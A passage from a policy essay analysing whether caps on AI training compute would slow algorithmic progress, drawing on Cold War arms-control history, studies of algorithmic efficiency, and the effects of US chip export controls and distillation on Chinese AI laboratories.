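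The dates suggest that the agreement did not cause the growth in warheads. The first MIRVed Minuteman missiles went on alert in August 1970 and the first Poseidon submarine went on patrol in March 1971, both more than a year before the signing. Podvig's records show that Soviet designers began work on their three MIRVed ICBMs in 1969 and 1970. Soviet leaders were then deciding whether to keep vulnerable missiles, useful only in a first strike, or build ones that could survive an attack. They chose to put missiles with multiple warheads in hardened silos. An older essay in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021) argues more generally that arms race theorists pay too much attention to how rivals react to each other and too little to the political roots of their programmes.

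Maurer could accept all of this, since officials who already had a promising weapon would naturally prefer a treaty that left it alone, and could protect the programme by choosing what to cap. The cruise missile is a better candidate for a weapon that the agreement encouraged. Laird asked Congress for money to start work on a submarine-launched version in June 1972, weeks after the signing, and the agreement did not limit such missiles. Even so, without a cap both sides would very probably have built MIRVs, and the Soviet Union might also have added more silos. On that reading, the agreement removed one part of the competition and left the rest much as it would have been.

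The American advantage in MIRVs did not last. The Soviet Union deployed its own four years after the United States, the same interval Huntington gives for the atomic bomb. He thought separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, so races in quality tend to make rivals more equal. Soviet missiles were also larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the heaviest type compared with three on a Minuteman. By the late 1970s, many Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all their ICBMs. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors remarked that the United States would not have deployed MIRVs if it had followed the old British rule against introducing weapons that make one's own fleet obsolete.

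The United States, however, stayed ahead in accuracy for longer than it realised. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220–280 metres of their targets. Podvig found Soviet test records showing that the actual figure was about 350–400 metres. Missiles as accurate as the Americans had feared did not enter service until 1988. The officials Maurer describes were therefore partly right about where the United States was strong. Their successors could not tell how large the advantage was, and the United States spent heavily on new missiles to close a gap that Podvig shows did not exist.

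### Where the likeness to compute fails

Compute is an input, unlike battleships and warheads, which are finished weapons. When the Washington treaty stopped work on battleships, shipyards could use the same steel and workers to build cruisers. A cap on a country's whole stock of chips would be more like a cap on the shipyards. It would also slow work on algorithms, so competition might shift to other areas less than it did in the 1920s. A cap on single training runs is closer to the naval case, since developers could use the same chips for other work.

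Algorithms also spread more easily than weapons. Soviet engineers who understood MIRVs still had to build the missiles, refit the silos and produce thousands of warheads. A laboratory that learns a rival's training method can use it in its next run, so a lead in algorithms could disappear faster than the American lead in MIRVs. This gives each side a stronger reason to spy than most weapons designers had, and a weaker reason to fund discoveries that its rival will soon have.

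The gain from MIRVs had a physical limit, because a missile can lift only so much weight. In tests, the Poseidon missile never carried more than fourteen warheads. Nobody knows of a similar limit for algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a fixed stock of chips would gain as much in fifteen months as American missiles gained from MIRVs during the 1970s.

Missiles were also easier to watch than algorithms are. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and new missiles had to be tested in flight, where the other side could track them. Even so, American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles for years. A developer can test a new algorithm inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing, so an AI agreement that limits algorithms as well as chips would have no obvious equivalent to the flight test.

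## Experiments and estimates: how far algorithms advance without more compute

Most calculations of how fast algorithms improve use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to Tadepalli. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a confidence interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

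### What the yearly rates measure

Other methods give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, quotes two estimates. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. A study of the prices of open models found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Estimates are higher when they include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This rate includes improvements in data as well as algorithms.

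The highest estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, are for catching up, or matching a capability that a frontier model already has. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 60-fold as the top of the published range. Catching up takes less compute than leading, partly because of distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

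Suppose a cap limits a developer to 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, and the developer wants to match a model that took 10²⁶, a size the largest runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer would need 4.2 years if efficiency grew threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at 60-fold. But the 60-fold rate is possible only if there is a leader the developer can copy. If the same cap applies to both rivals, each may soon rebuild past models, but after that it has to find its own improvements at a slower rate.

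All these rates are shaky because they come from comparing existing models whose training compute is often secret. Epoch AI reports error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year across the studies. The Epoch AI author also concedes that one of their own papers wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

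### How much compute it took to find the ideas

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the experiments behind individual advances. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and he would like governments to slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. He listed 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both developers had described the training in unusual detail.

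For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer experiments total 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, run on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations needed very few operations, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently. For example, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer spreads a model's working data over many chips. Its developers could check it with a few steps of training, but they needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

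Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The figures for each innovation in his appendix make the cap look stricter. A cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to GPT-2's training compute, would allow 21 of the 36 innovations. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any compute, so they all fall under the cap. Of the other 27, it would allow ten of the fifteen from before 2023 but only two of the twelve from 2023 and 2024. The compute used for a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

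The result for eight H100s has another weakness. Thirteen innovations have no figure for hardware speed, and nine of those used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their nominal speed would need about a year to perform 10²³ FLOP. Researchers could have done some of this work under the limit, but only very slowly.

Published papers also understate how much compute research takes. They leave out failed projects, later tests that confirm an idea in larger models, and work that closed laboratories don't publish. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to save them, so they could probably have managed with less compute. Barnett counts every innovation equally, even though a new way of splitting words into tokens improves efficiency far less than the Transformer did.

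### Which ideas need scale to work

Sanderson and colleagues measured how much individual innovations contribute. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, added one change at a time, and counted the training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. A gain of 2× means the modified model needed half as many steps.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
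|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding (encodes how far apart words are) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal values in a steady range) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (moves less data to and from the chip's memory) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (stores less data about earlier words) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

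They classify the first three changes as compute-independent because even tiny models benefit from them. They classify multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent because both made the smaller model worse but barely harmed the larger one. FlashAttention barely changes the number of training steps, but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

These tests support the classification only weakly. The combined gain from the three "independent" changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither "dependent" change beat the unmodified model. The runs also stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. Most of the case for compute-dependence therefore comes from the paper's review of earlier work, which includes estimates of the gain from the Transformer (20× to 50×) and from mixture-of-experts designs (7× to 11×). Co-author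 Henry Josephson wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that compute-dependent advances made up perhaps 99% of past gains.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the Transformer's dependence on scale more directly. They compared it with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each:

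Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute in FLOP, and "error" is the part of the prediction error that better training can remove. The Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× to 29×.

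Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They added estimates for other advances and arrived at a total efficiency gain of about 3,360×, which has three parts:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow in proportion to model size. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, this correction gains only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

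Each advance's share of the total gain is measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and adding Chinchilla scaling, the other scale-dependent advance, brings the share to 88%. In small models, all the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together gave a gain of only 7.9×. Adding estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisation still leaves the total below 100×, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

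The total of 3,360× is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude further. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap, because researchers have worked for years on training Transformers well at large scale and nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The two scale-dependent advances still account for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

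The share they estimate may even be too low, because they treat mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

Data could explain much of the gap between 3,360× and 22,000×. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han ran small experiments to compare the effect of replacing GPT-2's design with a modern one and the effect of replacing its web pages with the carefully filtered text of 2025. Most of the improvement came from the text. Small experiments probably exaggerate the text's share, because some design changes show little of their benefit at small scale. Filtering may also matter less in large models, since a paper that Forethought cites found that the benefit shrinks as compute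 grows, until it is better not to filter at all.

### Why a cheap discovery can need expensive training

Barnett expects algorithmic progress to continue under a tight cap, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may slow it substantially. The two findings are compatible because Barnett measures how much compute researchers used to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how the idea's benefit changes with the compute used in training. The table gives both measures for three advances.

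| Advance | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Gain in smaller models | Gain in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 8× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 352× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rotary position embedding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9× at 50 million parameters | 1.35× at 110 million parameters |

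The experiments that produced the Transformer used about a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute, so Barnett's cap would easily have allowed them. But a developer under the cap would have gained only part of the Transformer's benefit. The Chinchilla experiments used about fifty times GPT-2's training compute, so the cap would have ruled them out.

Scale can also affect whether researchers notice an idea. An advance that helps only large models looks ordinary in a small test, and researchers may never run a larger test of one that harms small models. Kaplan and colleagues reached their faulty rule partly because their models were small. Later work also traced the error to how they counted parameters and to a fixed setting in their training schedule, so more careful experiments at the same scale might have caught some of it. Forethought argues that discovery gets easier as compute grows, because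 even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would have allowed the experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's innovations, but the gains from scale-dependent advances would stop growing. A limit on a country's total stock of chips would restrict both the experiments and those gains.

### How small an experiment can be

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, 2.58 and −0.10, differ because only the first assumes that small experiments are good enough. The elasticity cannot be negative in economic theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

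Both figures were inferred from what laboratories bought. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by using about 26% more compute per employee, the elasticity is about 2.6. Between 2014 and 2024, the price of an operation fell steeply compared with wages, and laboratories bought far more operations per employee. They appear to have readily replaced labour with compute.

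The estimate of −0.10 uses the same purchase data but measures experiments relative to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, and on this reading they had little choice because researchers could not replace the experiments.

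Both figures rest on only 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption practically fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they need to measure for the second model. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

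Whitfill and Wu report that the results stay qualitatively similar under other choices, but this overstates how stable the higher figure is. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, though that estimate uses only 16 observations. It falls to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which is low enough to put a ceiling on what extra researchers can add. The lower figure is near or below zero in every test.

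By Barnett's figures, the compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold. Published experiments therefore shrank by about half each year relative to the frontier. This rough comparison fits poorly with an elasticity near zero, although laboratories may run the full-size tests later and never publish them. Josephson takes a middle position in Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably large enough to reveal most compute-dependent advances, which would put small research groups at a disadvantage but not a state with a large capped stock of chips.

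### Reading the past for research under a cap

Some of the measured progress came only from the rapid growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who kept the same modern design and only trained bigger models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but would show no yearly gain compared with an ordinary Transformer. A cap on training runs would immediately end this kind of gain.

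Forethought estimates how much algorithmic progress would remain without more compute, using larger figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months (roughly 3.3-fold a year) for developers whose compute followed the historical trend, and about every 13 months (roughly 1.9-fold a year) for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress comes from the Transformer, so without another discovery of that importance it would be much slower still.

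Scale-dependence makes less difference between two capped rivals than these numbers suggest. On the fitted curves, a developer with twice its rival's training compute gets about 1.3 times as much efficiency from the Transformer, which would raise its lead from 2 to 1 in compute to about 2.6 to 1 in effective compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute gets about six times as much efficiency, so scale-dependence mainly widens the gap between the largest developers and small ones.

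There are also reasons to expect progress at fixed compute to be faster than the past rate. A cap near today's frontier would hold developers at a scale they have only just reached, where many useful ideas may still be undiscovered, though Forethought thinks this could raise or lower the estimate. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the most likely cause. Progress has also come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. They need much more compute for inference, but a cap on training would not limit that.

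Rivals could also gain much from methods that already exist. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides past progress into compute, methods that all developers share and methods that belong to one developer. Frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the compute that different developers needed to reach the same capability varied by up to 61-fold. The least efficient developers would therefore gain far more by learning their most efficient rival's methods than they have gained from shared methods.

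The historical record is least informative about how researchers would behave when chips are scarce. Barnett expects them to test ideas in smaller models, abandon weak ones sooner and look for advances that suit modest amounts of compute. Until now they have had little reason to seek such advances, because an idea that improved only small models would soon have been useless to laboratories whose next model was several times larger.

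## Observation: Chinese laboratories under US chip controls

Chinese laboratories have had to manage with fewer chips since the US export controls began in October 2022, while American laboratories have faced no such limit. The controls only loosely resemble a compute cap, because they have slowed the growth of compute and a cap would stop it. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as summarised in The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says*, the compute behind the ten largest Chinese language models grew about threefold a year from late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. Three years at those rates would make the gap between the largest training runs 4.6 times as wide. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so they seem to act more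 like a tax than a limit.

### The rules and their leaks

The 2022 rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the rules to those. Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. They have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of the country since 2019 and have barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. Largely as a result, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, which questions whether China could keep up without American help.

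Chinese companies still rely heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of their AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some purchases are legal. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, though Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are made mainly for games and design work and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

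Foreign subsidiaries gave Chinese companies another route to chips. Licence rules had covered these subsidiaries since 2023, but the Commerce Department had to restate the requirement in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The technology site Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that subsidiaries had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese laboratories get access to restricted chips. The Commerce Department used to advise that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tencent therefore rents top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of them in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full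 of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a chip supplier knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, and data centres that already have Chinese customers get 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

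A cluster of that size is small but still useful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of their nominal speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the same. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years, so the rule leaves room for medium-sized models but not frontier ones.

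Enforcement could make a large difference. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But the new rule may face a legal challenge, since the Commerce Department had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought existing law did not. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

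### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some tests. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for R1. The widely reported cost of $6 million is weaker evidence of efficiency, because such figures usually cover a final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Three techniques explain much of how DeepSeek economised.

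R1 is a **mixture-of-experts** model. A small component called a router picks which blocks of the model process each token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter, training takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, one-eighteenth of the 4 × 10¹² it would take if every parameter were used. The gain in efficiency is smaller than that, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would perform better. The chips also still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Google researchers had developed the basic design years before, and DeepSeek divided its models into more and smaller blocks than was usual.

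**Multi-head latent attention.** A language model generates each token using all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries the information it contributes. Each layer of a large model has many units called heads that do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. With 128 heads, and 128 numbers in each key and value, one token takes up 128 × 2 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory before its arithmetic units are fully occupied.

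DeepSeek's models compress the token into one short list of perhaps 576 numbers and store only that. The model reconstructs a head's key and value when needed by multiplying the list by matrices it learned in training. In this example, the method cuts memory use 57-fold and adds a little arithmetic. Each chip can then serve more users or handle longer texts.

**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).** When developers reward a model's successful attempts, a success on an easy problem teaches little, so the software must compare each score with the score it should have expected. An older method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict that score. GRPO does without the second network:

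1. The model attempts the same problem several times, for example eight.
2. An automatic check gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two are correct, the average is 0.25.
3. The software subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here. Correct attempts get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.
4. It then adjusts the parameters so that attempts like the correct ones become more likely.

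If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, the adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs no second network, which saves considerable memory and compute for a laboratory with few chips.

All three techniques are just as useful to a laboratory with plenty of chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could adopt them at no cost.

### Where independent evaluators place the 2026 models

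DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026 and presented it as roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the strongest version and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But some of CAISI's tests were private, and developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen.

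Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July, did better on public rankings. It was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. It came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. By September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A joint American and British assessment found it well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

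In late November, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* adds that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

The table expresses such results as the time since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. The British estimate comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* and is based only on cyber tasks.

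| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese | 3 to 6 |
| Tom's Hardware, late November 2026 | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese | up to 9 |

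These estimates disagree about the trend. CAISI finds that the gap is widening, the UK institute finds that it is shrinking, and the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly steady. The lag also changes with each release, growing when an American model comes out and shrinking when a Chinese one follows. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* adds that all such figures give the age of the American model that China has already matched, which may differ from the time China will need to match today's best.

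The scores are imprecise as well. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, is six points wide. Epoch AI reports that an average gap of eight points between open and closed models on the same index corresponded to four months in 2026, so six points is about three months. Release dates may also understate Chinese laboratories' lag, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. In its December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, would add two months to the lag for this.

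### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how far Chinese laboratories would lag if the gap depended only on compute. In ChinaTalk's account, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP used the past relation between compute and capability to estimate that this difference should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

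A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose both sides use equally good algorithms and effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5-fold a year, with efficiency tripling. The lag is then the time that effective compute takes to grow 16-fold:

lag = ln 16 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.07 years, or about 12.8 months

A follower needs the equivalent of four times as many chips to make up half of that time, since 4 × 4 = 16. This is also how 80,000 Hours describes the effect of distillation.

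The result depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has only five times as much compute as China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including abroad. It estimates that strict enforcement of the controls would raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be from 3 to 17, depending on American policy and on how many chips China makes. The table applies the same formula to each figure.

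| Estimate | American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | 16 | 12.8 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 7.4 months |
| Rhodium Group, before stricter enforcement | 6 | 8.3 months |
| Rhodium Group, strict enforcement in 2027 | 12 | 11.5 months |
| Rhodium Group, lighter controls in 2030 | 3 to 5 | 5.1 to 7.4 months |
| Rhodium Group, strict enforcement in 2030 | 5 to 17 | 7.4 to 13.1 months |

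At a ratio of six, compute alone predicts a lag of about eight months. The observed lag is about seven months, which would leave almost no difference for distillation to explain. A ratio between laboratories is probably the better guide, because each country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. But accounts differ on what IFP's figure of 16 compares. ChinaTalk describes it as a ratio between leading laboratories, 80,000 Hours as a ratio between countries, and Heffernan as an advantage in training compute.

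The growth rate matters almost as much. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, a 16-fold shortage of compute amounts to a lag of under nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, longer than the formula's result of less than eleven months. If ChinaTalk's two extra months are right, the true lag is about nine months, and distillation and everything else that Chinese laboratories do well have made up only four of IFP's 13 months.

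### What followers take from the leader

Distillation is attractive because it skips the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model may fail a hard problem many times before solving it, and each attempt uses compute. A follower can train directly on the solution. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Followers can therefore skip more work than before.

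DeepSeek's experiments with its own models give some idea of how much distillation helps. A small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. In results listed by Epoch AI, a copy of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition problems and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. These mathematics results overstate the method's general benefit, and the savings were much smaller on a test of scientific knowledge. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold.

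The leader uses surprisingly little compute to produce the text that the follower needs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters per token, producing that text took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a two-hundredth of R1's training compute. The text is valuable because of the compute Anthropic had already used for training. An inspector counting chips under a treaty could not detect this transfer.

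Distillation doesn't replace the follower's own compute, though. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American AI companies, notes that the result depends partly on the follower's training compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning that the follower has to run itself. Its author works at the AI company Zyphra and says that Zyphra distils too.

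The extent of distillation by Chinese laboratories is disputed. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that in February 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting over 180 million messages in five months, and three American security agencies made similar allegations. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, which also concerned restricted chips, entirely unfounded.

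Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and wants tighter export controls. Its message counts don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed the February allegations and judged the likely effect "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that small independent laboratories distil because they lack data, and that Anthropic had not caught any big technology companies doing so. Anthropic has since attributed 151 million of the messages to Alibaba.

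American laboratories now hide more of their models' reasoning and watch for accounts that appear to be harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut harvesting by 90–99%, but it expects some users to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the measures hold, Chinese models should fall several months further behind over the next year. A wider gap would be hard to attribute to these measures, though, because the rule on rented chips came in the same season. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the limits on distillation.

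Followers have other advantages besides distillation. Epoch AI notes that most research compute goes to experiments, so a follower that knows what worked can repeat it with a fraction of the compute. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories that wait a few months can also buy the same datasets and training environments for much less. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute.

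### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Some observers think the controls made Chinese laboratories more inventive. A laboratory with few chips gains most from methods that save them, so it has reason to try risky ideas, while a laboratory with a huge training run under way may stick to proven methods because a failure would be so expensive. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on efficient models, and Chan told a House committee in April that their innovations are genuine and that distillation does not fully explain their progress. The same pattern may also hold within each country. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that three compute-heavy models, xAI's Grok 3 and 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro, were inefficient for their size.

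Ho nevertheless doubts that laboratories short of compute find better algorithms faster. Those with more compute can run more experiments and test ideas that show a benefit only at scale. They also pay better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. ChinaTalk agrees, adding that American advances in efficiency far outnumber Chinese ones, and that the Chinese advances spread to American laboratories anyway.

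Ho focuses on whether an advance helps one side more than the other. Distillation favors the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to copy. Most other advances help both sides about equally, since American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs.

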